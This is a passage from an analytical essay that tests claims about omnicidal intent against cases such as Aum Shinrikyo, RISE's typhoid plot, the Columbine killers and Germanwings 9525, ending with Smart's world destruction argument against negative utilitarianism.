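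The sect's scientists set up secret laboratories, and in 1990 members released a biological agent in Tokyo to punish voters. That attack failed, as did further attempts in 1993. Members travelled to Congo in 1992 to look for the Ebola virus. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that the sect sought nuclear weapons and a machine for causing earthquakes, although its ambitions far exceeded its abilities.

Outsiders could see little of this. Shimazono, writing within months of the police raids of 1995, describes 1991 and most of 1992 as fairly calm years in which Aum staged dance operettas, translated Buddhist scriptures and did better than a rival religion in a television debate. Shimazono suspects that the leaders then revived the apocalyptic prophecies because people were leaving the communes, few were replacing them, and the group needed a new sense of purpose, but calls this largely conjecture.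 If it is right, Asahara's prophecies were partly meant to keep the group together, which makes them a less reliable guide to what he wanted for the rest of the world.

In June 1994 Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting judges hearing a case against it. The attack killed eight people and injured about 140. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains that passed through Kasumigaseki, the government district. The agency counts 13 people killed and more than 5,800 injured, based on the victims the state had recognised for compensation by 2010. A fourteenth victim died in March 2020 after 25 years of illness. The Japan Times now reports 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured, while many older accounts, including Torres's, give 12 dead.

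On 18 March 1995, Asahara learned that the police were likely to raid Aum's buildings and ordered the subway attack, which took place two days before the raids. The agency concludes that he wanted to disrupt the investigation, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project also considers this more likely than an attempt to start a cosmic war. Torres instead presents the attack as an attempt to set off a chain of events leading to the apocalypse. Kallenborn and Ackerman write in their shorter article that Aum hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union no longer existed in 1995. The attack is therefore weak evidence that Aum wanted to end the world, though the group's earlier sermons and weapons programme still need explaining.

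### Who was supposed to survive

Torres quotes Aum's teaching that the survivors of Armageddon would be people "with great karma" and those under the sect's protection. The agency also attributes to Asahara the claim that Aum alone would survive the end of the century.

The sect also made practical arrangements for survival. In a sermon printed in May 1990, Asahara said that a refuge for between 1,500 and 2,000 people was almost ready, and that he wanted to build a better nuclear shelter on another site of about 15 hectares. Later he talked of an underwater city. In 1994 Aum set up a shadow government of 22 ministries, with Asahara as "sacred ruler", to prepare for Armageddon. These included a ministry of finance, which suggests that Aum expected some people to still be alive afterwards.

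Aum therefore fails all three parts of the test for omnicidal intent. It did not want every human dead, did not want its own members dead, and expected human life to continue under its leadership. The only complication is that in the same 1990 sermon, Asahara told followers to be ready for death at any time and spoke of entering heaven. He planned for them to survive in the shelters, and heaven was evidently a consolation in case the shelters failed.

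A sect that expects to inherit the Earth can still do enormous harm. If Aum had somehow started a world war, the war could have killed its own members as well as outsiders, even though the sect believed it would survive.

### Three other cases

The Islamic State had a far larger army than Aum and followed a much older prophecy. According to Torres, its followers believed that their leader was the eighth of twelve caliphs who would rule before the end of the world. They expected to defeat the "Romans", meaning the West, near the Syrian town of Dabiq. A third of the victorious army would then take Constantinople by supernatural means, after which the Antichrist would appear and Jesus would descend in Damascus. Finally, God would judge those who rejected Islam and cast them into hell.

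Torres classified the group as close to omnicidal in August 2016 and excluded it in December. The August article focuses on the prophecy and the December one on territory, but even in the prophecy, the fighters' task is to win a war, and God ends the world. Because a person may long for Judgment Day without wanting to kill everyone himself, the test has to be based on what he would do.

Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in March 1997, was nearly the opposite. Its leaders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, taught that aliens had planted the seeds of humanity and were coming back to collect a few spiritually advanced people. Members believed the "recycling" of the Earth was coming anyway, so they had no reason to bring it about themselves.

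The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan sect, fits Torres's scheme less well. Torres lists it among groups that advocated mass suicide, but also writes that it "slaughtered" 778 people after a prophecy failed and members grew restless. The figure comes from press reports in 2000. The killings sound like mass murder inside the group, and nothing in the account suggests an attempt to harm the rest of humanity.

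| Group | All humans dead? | Themselves included? | For good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | No, the chosen live | No | No |
| Islamic State | No, its army wins | Some fighters | Left to God |
| Heaven's Gate | Expected, not attempted | Yes | Not its aim |
| Ugandan movement | No sign of it | Many members killed | No sign of it |

None of the four groups passes the test. The promise of survival also appears on the American far right. Kallenborn and Ackerman classify the Covenant, the Sword and the Arm of the Lord, a Christian militia, as cathartic utopian. The militia trained 1,200 recruits at its Endtime Overcomer Survival Training School.

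### Why has no sect wanted both?

Torres found it intriguing that no notable sect had combined mass suicide with killing everyone else. Doctrine, recruitment, or luck might explain this.

Doctrine seems to explain much of why apocalyptic groups tend not to seek both their own deaths and everyone else's. A group that expects to inherit a purified Earth needs some of its members to survive. If members instead believe they are leaving for somewhere better, they have little reason to care what happens to the planet afterwards, and even less to spend years trying to destroy it.

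That is a tendency, though, and a new prophet could depart from it. Aum had a reason to kill outsiders for their own good, and Heaven's Gate had a reason for believers to abandon their bodies. A sect that combined these reasons would have a coherent case for killing everyone, including its own members. Torres similarly warns that the ingredients of a truly omnicidal ideology already exist in our culture.

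Recruitment is a less convincing explanation, because a leader may not need to recruit people for the real plan. Aum recruited well by promising health, psychic powers and a place in the shelter, which attract people more easily than the death of everyone they know. In 1990 it called a gathering on the island of Ishigaki because of a prophecy that a comet threatened the world, and many of the roughly 1,270 people who attended moved into its communes. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, and many of them, including some in senior positions, apparently did not know the extent of the weapons programme. Between 80% and 90% of members left after the attack. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect the members of a world-destroying group to share its motive, but Aum suggests that a small inner circle could hide its motive from the other members and use them for money, labour and cover.

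Timing may matter more than recruitment in keeping suicidal sects from attempting omnicide. A group can kill itself in a few days, but trying to kill everyone else would take years of work. Members who sincerely want to leave the world would have to delay their own deaths that long and stay convinced while they waited. Sects that choose suicide die before they can become a wider threat.

Chance is hard to rule out as the reason no sect has yet combined the two aims, because there are so few cases. Torres names six movements in making the comparison, four that leaned towards destroying the world and two that killed their own members. If one in ten violent apocalyptic sects combined these aims, the probability of finding none in a random sample of six would still be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The six are well-known examples rather than a random sample, which makes the evidence weaker still. The absence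 of such a sect so far is mildly reassuring, and the doctrinal explanation gives some reason to expect it to continue, but neither justifies much confidence about the next century.

### Will there be more of them?

In 2016, Torres forecast that apocalyptic movements would grow over the coming decades, mainly because of climate change and the loss of species. Torres draws on Juergensmeyer, the sociologist who interviewed Aum's members. Juergensmeyer holds that people tend to see a crisis in cosmic terms when it threatens their identity and dignity, when losing would be unthinkable, and when ordinary human effort cannot solve it. Many religions also list floods, droughts and famines among the signs of the end, so a deteriorating environment could seem to confirm what believers already expect.

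Torres's main example is the Islamic State. A 2015 study linked climate change to a severe drought in Syria and the drought to the civil war, in which the group grew powerful. Even if every link holds, this explains how the group got its opportunity but not why it was apocalyptic. Most people who lived through the drought did not join it.

Aum is hard to fit to the theory. It arose in a rich and peaceful country, and it largely created the crises that drove it to violence: a death it had to hide, quarrels with its neighbours and a humiliating election. Asahara preached about environmental destruction, but as one of many signs of the end. Juergensmeyer's conditions may well describe how Aum's members felt. If so, a sect can produce the necessary sense of crisis by itself, and the state of the climate will be a poor predictor of where the next such sect appears.

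Torres had other reasons too. More than 60% of humanity is likely to be Christian or Muslim by 2050, and if the share of extremists stays the same, their number will grow with the number of believers. The argument depends entirely on that assumption. Torres also expects rapid technological change to unsettle people and provoke new prophecies, perhaps one day from a sect that believes an AI is God's instrument.

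Events since 2016 have offered little support for the forecast. The Islamic State lost Dabiq that October without the promised battle, and lost the last of its Syrian territory in 2019. Jihadist groups still pose a major threat in Europe, but Japan Today's *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* describes the newer danger as a movement driven mostly by young people online seeking violent thrills. That sounds closer to Torres's idiosyncratic actors than to apocalyptic religious groups.

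Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, but Aum still has small successor groups. *オウム真理教*, a feature published by the Public Security Intelligence Agency for the attack's thirtieth anniversary, puts their membership at about 1,600, compared with 11,400 for Aum in 1995. The Japan Times (2025) reported that more than 860 people joined in the decade to 2023, 52% of them in their twenties or younger. The agency considers the groups as dangerous in essence as they ever were, citing their devotion to Asahara and their continued use of his teachings. The World Religions and Spirituality Project says they have renounced violence. The agency has good reasons to keep watching them, but it describes no new plan for an attack.

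Wrongly labeling groups "the next Aum" also does harm. For years after 1995, the Japanese media gave that label to one group after another, none of which showed any violent tendencies.

This evidence is not a worldwide count of apocalyptic movements, and Torres's forecast covers decades, so ten years is too short to show whether it is right. Some of the dates Torres singled out are still ahead, including 2039, the 1,200th anniversary of the Mahdi's disappearance in the Twelver Shia tradition, when the historian David Cook thinks violent messianic movements could emerge. But Torres's forecast is about apocalyptic movements in general, and more of them would not necessarily mean more omnicidal ones. If future sects resemble the known ones, most will want to be among the survivors.

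## Would radical environmentalists destroy humanity to save other life?

Aum Shinrikyo and similar sects expected some of their own people to survive the catastrophe. Radical environmentalism looks more likely to produce someone who wants no survivors, because its most extreme adherents see humanity itself as the problem. But very few people have concluded that no one should survive, and the best-known group to plan mass murder for the sake of nature intended its own members to live, much as Aum did.

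### The ecological argument for extinction

Torres introduces the reasoning with a comparison. Suppose scientists found that populations of wild vertebrates had fallen by 52% in forty years, that a mass extinction had begun, and that a single species, the American cockroach, was almost entirely responsible. Torres expects that we would exterminate the cockroach. The findings are real, but the species responsible is ours. (Torres takes the 52% to mean that half of all wild vertebrates have gone. It is really an average of the declines in the populations that scientists monitor, but the argument only needs the damage to be severe.)

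The full argument has five steps:

1. Humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature.
2. Humans are driving many other species to extinction.
3. Those species would do better if humans were gone.
4. The gain to them would outweigh the loss of humanity.
5. It would therefore be right to kill everyone.

Biocentrism supplies only the first step of the argument. The second is a scientific question, and the third is plausible for most wild species, although humans are the only species that could deflect an asteroid.

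The fourth step does not follow from the first three, because valuing human life equally with other life does not make it worthless. If a person counts for as much as a wolf, the death of eight billion people is as bad as the death of eight billion wolves. Someone who calls human extinction a gain must believe either that the lives of other species together outweigh human lives, or that species and ecosystems matter more than the individuals in them. Deep ecology can lean toward the second view, since some of its thinkers, as Kallenborn and Ackerman note, rank other living things above human beings. But the platform that the philosophers Arne Naess and George Sessions wrote for the movement in 1984 values both human and non-human life, and calls for a much smaller human population rather than extinction.

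The last step depends on the premise that killing innocent beings is permissible whenever the overall result is better. Biocentrism doesn't imply this. Someone who extends moral concern to every living thing has, if anything, more reason than most people to object to killing. The missing premise is easy to overlook in the cockroach comparison because most of us already feel free to kill cockroaches, but a consistent biocentrist would hesitate to kill one.

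Even someone who thinks killing people to save other life is justified does not need to kill everyone. A small human population would threaten far fewer species than the present one, so the argument supports drastically reducing human numbers before it supports extinction. Someone who wants to kill everyone must also believe that any survivors would eventually multiply and do the same damage again. This may explain why the few people who call for extinction tend to describe humanity as a disease, since a disease can return if any of it is left.

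### Three positions under one label

The word "ecoterrorist" merges three positions that have little in common beyond a low opinion of what humans have done to the planet.

Supporters of voluntary extinction want people to choose to stop having children so that humanity dies out. They include the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and the Church of Euthanasia, an American group that uses shocking slogans. An editorial in the Church's magazine, Snuff It, says members commit only to not having children and that everything else, including suicide, is optional. Supporters of voluntary extinction accept roughly the first four steps of the argument but reject the fifth, and they are not terrorists of any kind.

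A second position is that industrial society must be destroyed. Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, wanted a revolution against the economic and technological basis of society, which he thought might be sudden or might take decades. Torres sums up his aim with the slogan "Back to the Pleistocene". Humans lived in the Pleistocene, so this aim does not require their extinction. Billions of people depend on modern farming and transport for food and would starve if these suddenly failed, but Kaczynski did not make those deaths his goal.

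The third position is that everyone should be killed. Of the environmental cases described by Torres and by Kallenborn and Ackerman, only two clearly express it, and both are texts. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto calls humanity an "alien species" and a "cancer" to be removed from the planet. The 1989 *Earth First! Journal* article calls for a virus that would kill only humans, though it may be partly a joke, since it gives our species a scatological Latin name. Neither text shows how many people agreed with it or whether its author would have acted. Kallenborn and Ackerman report no attack or attempted attack connected with either.

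Pentti Linkola, the Finnish activist who spoke of pressing a button to kill millions, does not belong among the environmentalists who want to end humanity. Ten million deaths would kill only about one in 800 people alive today.

Violent metaphors are poor evidence of the third position. Reason's *Malthusian Terrorist Product of a Green Climate of Hate?* quotes the anti-whaling campaigner Paul Watson on curing the biosphere of "the human virus", and presents this as the sort of rhetoric that fed James Lee's beliefs. But Watson evidently expected some people to survive, because just before that line he proposes that people eat local food and that communities that need fish catch them by hand.

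### RISE

RISE came closest to committing mass murder because of ecological beliefs. Its founders were Steven Pera, 18, and Allen Schwandner, 19, students at a city college in Chicago. According to *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), Pera was a C student who had dropped every course except biology. He also volunteered at a hospital laboratory, which ejected him after staff found him growing cultures unrelated to its research. Police had arrested Schwandner several times in the previous few months, including for theft and burglary.

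The two apparently founded the group in mid-November 1971. Koerner (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, quotes a case study describing a six-page manifesto that Schwandner kept in his apartment. Schwandner argued that humanity was destroying itself and the planet. He thought the only way to preserve the environment was to wipe out the human race except for a select group who would live in harmony with nature. He reportedly wanted this group to consist of eight couples, who would repopulate the Earth. A police informant recalled that the "R" in the group's name stood for Reconstruction, the "S" for Society and the "E" for Extermination, but could not remember what the "I" stood for.

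RISE's founders first targeted the entire population of the world, but soon narrowed their target to the residents of five states around Chicago (Tucker, 1999, *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*). The group had seven or eight members when two recruits, who had received injections meant to protect them from typhoid, became alarmed and went to the police on 16 January 1972. Officers arrested Pera and Schwandner two days later, about two months after the group formed.

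Officials disagreed about how serious the danger had been. Police believed that the pair were within days of contaminating Chicago's water. The N.Z. Press Association's *Poison plot alleged* quotes the city's water commissioner, who said that there had been "no overt act" and called the story a rumour. He was too dismissive, since later tests apparently confirmed that the two had typhoid bacteria. But having the bacteria does not mean that they could have killed most people in Chicago, let alone most of humanity.

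Pera and Schwandner skipped bail and fled to Cuba by way of Jamaica. Cuba sentenced Schwandner to six years in prison, where he seems to have died. Six hijackers expelled from Cuba said he had been beaten to death in 1974 (Petaque and Braden, 1978, *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?*). Pera returned to the United States, surrendered, and received five years' probation, a light sentence given what the prosecutor had first accused him of planning.

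That prosecutor, Edward Hanrahan, had said that the immunised members were to form a "new master race", and Carus reports that he described RISE as a white racist organisation. But according to the case study's summary of the manifesto, which does not mention race, Schwandner wanted survivors who agreed on how to solve the world's problems. The manifesto is better evidence of his motive than a statement made just after the arrests, though Hanrahan may have had other grounds for his claim.

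On either account, RISE does not meet the test for omnicidal intent, because its founders meant to be among the survivors who repopulated the Earth. In their shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman write that RISE wanted to destroy humanity so that it could repopulate the Earth, but this is true only if "humanity" means everyone except the intended survivors. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism* attributes "fantasies of apocalyptic regeneration" to the group. That description seems right, and it puts RISE closer to Aum than to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

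The original plan could have ended the species even if it had succeeded. Disease, infertility or a few accidents could have stopped a group of only sixteen people from restarting humanity. Extinction would then have been an agential error that followed a deliberate massacre. This risk matters when assessing the danger from such a group, but it does not change what Schwandner and Pera wanted.

### Would James Lee have pressed the button?

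James Lee had been protesting against the Discovery Channel for years when he entered its headquarters in Silver Spring, Maryland, on 1 September 2010 and took three hostages. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Hostages planned escape* reports that his guns were starter pistols, but he was also carrying homemade pipe bombs. Police shot him dead after a standoff of about four hours. According to CTV News' *Police kill gunman who held 3 at U.S. Discovery Channel*, all three hostages escaped safely, as did the 1,900 people who worked in the building.

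The manifesto Lee posted online gives some support to Torres's guess that Lee would "probably" have pressed the sterilising button. The Daily Beast's *Discovery Gunman's Extreme Environmentalism* (2010) quotes his description of humans as "the most destructive, filthy, pollutive creatures around". Salon (2010) quotes his demand that the channel replace its programmes about babies with ones encouraging "human sterilization and infertility". An extract in Catholic Exchange (2010) shows that he wanted to stop "the human race from breeding any more". If everyone had obeyed him, humanity would have died out in little more than a century. He had also shown he was willing to use force.

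But Lee used force against a television company to make it broadcast programmes that would persuade viewers. He did not demand forced sterilisation, which the button would cause. He may also have wanted fewer people rather than none. Potok notes in *Apparent Eco-Terrorist Holding Hostages at TV Building* that Lee's 2008 rally called for solutions to the population explosion, and that he singled out immigrants for having "filthy human children". Someone with those concerns might be satisfied with a smaller population, or with fewer children from the people he despised.

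Torres's guess that Lee would "probably" have pressed a sterilisation button is reasonable, but it does not show that Lee was omnicidal, because Torres chose a button that matched Lee's demands. There is much less evidence that he would have pressed a button that killed everyone. In the lines Torres quotes, the closest Lee came to calling for this was describing living parents as "current pollution". He may well have met the condition of not valuing his own survival, since he walked into the building with explosives strapped to his body and an NCJRS account of the police response describes him as a suicide bomber, but nothing in these accounts shows that he wanted everyone else dead.

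### Sabotage that spares people

A common objection to treating environmentalists as a threat to humanity is that even their illegal actions have nearly always avoided killing people. Torres accepts that the great majority of environmental movements have been peaceful. The FBI once ranked affiliates of the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front among the most serious domestic terrorist threats in the United States, but those groups mostly burned or damaged property, and their attacks there are not known to have killed anyone.

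Torres worries that the Earth Liberation Front's largest group of members was well-educated men who understood technology, because such people might one day be able to make something far worse than a firebomb. But these men repeatedly chose targets and methods that spared lives, which is better evidence of what they want than their education is. To become omnicidal, a member would have to abandon the movement's main rule about violence and also accept the extra premise about killing.

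The objection is weaker against people outside the movement. Pera, Schwandner, Lee and Kaczynski all acted outside the Earth Liberation Front, so its rules did not restrain them. A newer current, eco-extremism, draws partly on Kaczynski and rejects restraint altogether. A writer in its journal, Atassa, calls it "a love poem to violence and criminality", and another passage declares war on everything civilised and defends the individual's freedom to kill. Eco-extremists are plainly more dangerous to the people around them than saboteurs who burn empty buildings. But their declared enemy is civilisation, and the same passage describes their purpose as recovering the wild and reviving their ancestors' warrior instincts, which would require some humans to remain.

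## What kind of lone individual would take everyone with them?

Torres's idiosyncratic actors act out of a private grievance, despair or a delusion. They don't need a movement or doctrine, unlike radical environmentalists and apocalyptic sects, who act on ideas that other people share.

Torres may be right that idiosyncratic actors are the type with the most potential members, but that is partly because they can have any motive, whereas religious terrorists must hold certain beliefs. Torres also describes the type in two ways that fit different people. *Agential Risks* describes people who want to destroy humanity or civilisation, while the *Bulletin* article describes people, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many people as possible before dying. Many killers fit only the second description, since someone can want a high death toll without wanting everyone dead.

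US authorities adopted the label "nihilistic violent extremism" in 2025 for some attackers with no recognisable agenda. *Killers without a cause* (Whoriskey, 2026) reports that these attackers' manifestos express contempt for humanity and a desire to see civilisation collapse.

Torres anticipates the objection that a few strange cases prove little, and replies that rare exceptions are the people to worry about once individuals can obtain world-destroying technology. This is a good reason to study such cases, but it also makes a mistake about any one of them serious.

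### The Columbine killers

Eric Harris, 18, and Dylan Klebold, 17, attacked their high school in Colorado on 20 April 1999. They shot dead 12 students and a teacher and then killed themselves. The toll rose to 14 in 2025, when a coroner ruled that the death of a woman partially paralysed in the attack was a homicide (The Colorado Sun).

Harris and Klebold had planned a much bigger attack than the one they carried out at Columbine. Torres writes that they wanted it to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing, and that their bombs could have killed all 488 people in the cafeteria if the bombs had gone off. The psychologist Peter Langman (2008), in *The Search for Truth at Columbine*, concludes that the pair had no specific targets. In a video, Harris left his belongings to two of his best friends "if you guys live". Fox News (2015) reports a hit list of at least 42 entries, but the bombs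 could have killed anyone in the cafeteria, whether or not they were on the list.

Harris and Klebold did spare a few people. Just before the attack, Harris met a classmate, Brooks Brown, outside the school and told him to go home, although he had threatened Brown more than a year earlier. Klebold let an acquaintance leave the library.

Torres's guess about the doomsday button covers both boys, but the passages about ending humanity are Harris's. Klebold's journal is mostly about loneliness, depression and suicide. Harris wrote that no one should survive, and that he thought he would want humans to go extinct. Langman (2009), in *Themes in the Writings of Eric Harris*, prints these lines alongside others that contradict them. Harris wanted to kill everyone "except about 5 people". He wrote that he would have used nuclear weapons on the world, but there were around ten people he did not want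 to die. He would have spared up to 100 people at his school alone. He also imagined a planet reserved for himself and those he chose, and wondered whether to leave some tribes alive in the rainforest.

Salon's *Kill mankind. No one should survive* (1999) describes Harris's target shrinking from mankind to Denver to one school. Langman presents these scales as passing moods. On either reading, Harris did not consistently aim for human extinction. He is still the clearest example of a killer whose personal hatred sometimes extended to the whole species. But his fantasy of inheriting the Earth with a chosen few is closer to RISE's plan than to true omnicide.

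### Marvin Heemeyer

Heemeyer, the welder who lost a zoning dispute, plotted his revenge for more than a year. According to The Spokesman-Review's *20 years after a bulldozer rampage in a small Colorado town*, he drove his armoured bulldozer into 13 buildings in Granby, including the town hall and the offices of the local newspaper. That newspaper's article on the notes he left behind, *‘It’s interesting how everyone lost’* (Sky-Hi News, 2004), names specific people from his list of "targets".

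Torres offers Heemeyer as a model of someone who might try to destroy civilisation without meaning to kill anyone, because sympathetic residents said he went out of his way to avoid injuring people, though Torres concedes that luck may have played a part. According to Snopes (2017), the sheriff's department thought luck mattered more than intent, arguing that 11 of the 13 buildings had people in them moments before he struck. The Denver Gazette's *The ‘Killdozer’ rampage that caused $7 million of damage* (2025) adds that he wrecked the home of a widow whose husband he felt had wronged him, and that he fired a rifle at what were presumably propane tanks.

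Heemeyer therefore blamed quite specific people, though he was careless about who might die. His grudge did not extend to most of Granby or to the rest of the world. Torres asks what would happen if a person like him held a grudge against civilisation as a whole, but that person would differ from Heemeyer in whom he blamed, which is the one respect that matters here.

### Andreas Lubitz

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, a 27-year-old co-pilot for the German airline Germanwings, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board, including himself.

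The French air accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2016 that co-pilot Andreas Lubitz had deliberately crashed Germanwings Flight 9525. He had suffered from depression during his training, and his symptoms from December 2014 onwards were consistent with a psychotic depressive episode. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor recommended psychiatric hospital treatment, but Lubitz did not tell his employer.

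He seems to have wanted to die. German prosecutors found no suicide note, and nothing suggests that he had a grievance against the passengers. A former girlfriend told the tabloid *Bild* after the crash that he had talked of doing something that would make everyone know his name, but such an interview is weak evidence of his motive. He killed everyone on the plane and nobody outside it, although the plane may have hit an uninhabited mountainside simply because that was where the route took him.

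Unlike Harris, who hated nearly everyone, and Heemeyer, who hated a few people, Lubitz may have hated nobody. If so, the other 149 people aboard died because he used the plane to kill himself and did not care enough about them to choose another way. Someone that indifferent might conceivably let billions die in the course of his own suicide. Such a person would be extremely dangerous but not omnicidal, because he would not want everyone else dead. Indifference may not fully explain what Lubitz did, however, since he could have died alone.

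### From killing many to killing everyone

Torres's guess about the Columbine killers is based on their being both homicidal and suicidal. Three further assumptions are needed to infer that someone who killed many people and then died would kill everyone.

One is that hatred spreads from a group to the whole species. Torres asks what would have happened if the boys had extended their hatred of their schoolmates to the world, but then drops that condition and answers that they would have pressed the button.

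Langman (2023) describes how ideological killers hold entire populations guilty of one person's act. Brenton Tarrant, who murdered Muslims in New Zealand, cited the death of a girl in a jihadist attack in Sweden. But such killers usually don't hate everyone, because they claim to be defending a group of their own. To hate the whole species, a killer would have to give up every group he belongs to and everybody he likes. Harris came closer to this than most killers, but he kept making exceptions.

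The inference also assumes that fame and revenge need no surviving audience. Torres suggests that a bullied killer could show others "who's boss" by going out with "the ultimate bang", but after human extinction no one would be left to see it. Harris wrote that he wanted to make a lasting impression on the world. *Influences on the Ideology of Eric Harris* (Langman, 2010) compares this line with Charles Manson's wish to shock the world. Even when Harris wrote that he wanted to kill all but five people, he addressed a reader lucky enough to have escaped him.

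That audience included other killers. SchoolShooters.info's *Eric Harris* describes a diagram tracing Columbine's influence on more than 30 later attacks. *True Crime Community*, an analysis of the Annunciation Church shooting, describes an attacker who had been fascinated by violence for more than eleven years and came to identify with the Columbine killers. Someone who wants a place in this line of killers needs there to be other people after him.

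Kallenborn and Ackerman partly answer this by suggesting that a person who destroyed humanity might be sending a message to God, nature, a future species or aliens. Revenge may need an audience less than fame does, since some avengers would be satisfied that their enemies were dead even if nobody knew why. The assumption could therefore hold for some people, but less clearly for Harris, who wrote for human readers.

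Finally, the inference assumes that a person would act on a stated wish when given a real choice. About six months before the attack, Harris told himself that he "must not be sidetracked by my feelings of sympathy, mercy", according to the Taipei Times (2006), which suggests that he expected to have such feelings. He went on to murder people, so his stated wish to kill was not empty, but he also let Brown go.

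Most people who think about killing never do it. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) summarises a survey of 7,034 Americans in which 3.3% had seriously thought about shooting another person in the past year, equivalent to more than 8.5 million people, and 7.3% had considered it at some point in their lives. Fewer than 20,000 Americans a year now die in gun homicides, so more than 400 people seriously consider shooting someone each year for every person killed.

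That ratio can't be applied directly to a doomsday button. The button would remove some deterrents, such as the fear of prison and the need to face a victim, but it would add another by killing everyone the person loves. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. An impulsive person with a button would also have no time to reconsider.

None of this proves that Harris would have refused, and Torres's guess is reasonable for him on one of his worst days. The guess is much weaker for Klebold, and we can learn almost nothing from it about other people who kill and then die.

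### What research on mass killers supports

Research on mass killers supports the suicidal half of Torres's inference much better than the omnicidal half. A 2018 FBI study of 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 found that 48% had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour before the attack. The researchers identified a grievance in 79% of cases, most often about how somebody had treated the shooter personally or at work. In 64% of cases, the shooter had targeted at least one specific victim. People like this often do not value their own survival, but their anger is usually directed at particular people.

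The grievances killers describe may not be their main motives. Torres believes that revenge on bullies was probably the deeper motive at Columbine, and cites a study that linked two-thirds of premeditated school shootings to bullying. Langman found twelve reasons for killing in Harris's writings, and only one concerned people picking on him. Most of the others expressed contempt for people he considered inferior. Fox News quotes a journal entry in which Harris complains bitterly about classmates who left him out, so the grievance was real, even if it was not the main motive. The difference matters because contempt for nearly everybody, unlike revenge on bullies, has no natural limit.

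The evidence on mental health is mixed. Only a quarter of the shooters in the FBI study had a known diagnosis, but Langman cites research that found more psychological problems among lone attackers than among those in groups. In *Why Kids Kill*, he sorts ten school shooters into psychopathic, psychotic and traumatised types. He classes Harris as psychopathic and Klebold as psychotic, although the two boys planned their massacre together. No diagnosis identifies a person who wants humanity to end, and the great majority of people with any of these conditions never kill anyone.

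Nobody in these studies had the means to kill more than a tiny fraction of humanity. The studies can show how often such people were suicidal or had a particular enemy, but not what any of them would have done with the power to kill everyone.

### Murder-suicide on the largest scale

Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that extreme depression or personal trauma could turn into a hatred of people in general and lead to a "macroscopic version of murder-suicide", in which someone who has decided to die would kill the rest of humanity first.

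The idea explains how one state of mind could satisfy both of Torres's conditions, since a person who sees no value in life might stop valuing both their own survival and everyone else's. However, most murder-suicides happen within families or between partners, and the killer usually chooses the victims because of that relationship, which is different from wanting billions of strangers dead. Lubitz did kill strangers, but nothing suggests that he hated people in general, and Kallenborn and Ackerman do not name anyone who fits the description.

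They also mention people with severe mental illness who believe they have been told to end the world. Such cases don't require any of the three assumptions behind Torres's inference. The person would not have to hate anyone, the source of the instructions would be the only audience that mattered, and a sense of duty might last longer than anger. Heemeyer believed that God had asked him to carry out his attack. Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the Boston Marathon bombers, told a friend that a voice in his head gave him orders, although it is unclear whether the voice ordered the bombing.

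A person with severe delusions can still be organised enough to act on them. Langman points out that the Virginia Tech killer, Seung Hui Cho, attended classes, handed in assignments and planned his attack while he had paranoid and grandiose delusions. Neither Heemeyer nor Tsarnaev is known to have believed that he had orders to kill everyone, but the content of a delusion is hard to predict, so this is only limited reassurance.

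Some murder-suicides come from pity rather than hatred. A suicidal parent may kill a child, believing the child would only suffer if left behind. Someone who felt that way about all of humanity would be much closer to Smart's benevolent world-exploder than to Harris.

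## Does the aim of minimising suffering imply a duty to destroy the world?

Negative utilitarianism aims only to minimise suffering, and the strict form of the theory implies a duty to kill everyone painlessly if one could. R. N. Smart invented the benevolent world-exploder to refute the theory on these grounds, an objection now called the world destruction argument. The world-exploder would kill even people whose lives are mostly happy, because they would still suffer a little, whereas a parent who kills a child out of pity usually believes that the child's life would be mostly suffering. Several milder forms of negative utilitarianism avoid the duty to destroy the world in at least some cases.

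### Popper and Hedenius

The theory grew out of a proposal by the philosopher Karl Popper, who was trying to make politics less dangerous. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he suggested replacing the aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". Popper saw no moral symmetry between happiness and suffering. In a passage reprinted in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, he writes that human suffering makes a direct appeal for help, whereas nobody has a similar duty to make a contented man happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain.

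His political reason was that rulers could use the greatest happiness principle as an excuse for "a benevolent dictatorship", a warning quoted in NPTEL's *Module 6*, an Indian course text. He wanted governments to fight avoidable misery and leave happiness mostly to private initiative. In the sentence containing his formula, which Blaive quotes more fully, he also asks people to share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a food shortage, as equally as possible, which presupposes that their society will continue.

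Ingemar Hedenius was probably the first philosopher to make the world destruction argument, which Knutsson (2019) traces to his 1955 Swedish book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). Hedenius applied the argument to his own theory. He believed that good things cannot make up for some evils, and he saw that this might favour ending everything. His theory still gave happiness some weight, so the earliest known version of the argument already applied to a view less extreme than the one Smart attacked.

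### Smart's argument

Smart's two-page paper, *Negative Utilitarianism*, appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1958. Some catalogues wrongly attribute it to his brother J. J. C. Smart, a well-known utilitarian who published an essay with the same title in 1989. But the 1958 paper carries the name R. N. Smart, and in the later essay J. J. C. Smart credits "my brother Ninian Smart" with extracting the theory from Popper's remarks.

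In *Negative Utilitarianism* (R. N. Smart, 1958), the central case is a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race. Smart called the example fanciful, though "unfortunately much less so" than it would once have seemed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an act is right only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering.
2. A ruler has a weapon that would kill every human being instantly and painlessly.
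3. If the ruler does not use it, people will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
4. Using the weapon would therefore lead to less suffering than not using it.
5. So the ruler has a duty to use it.
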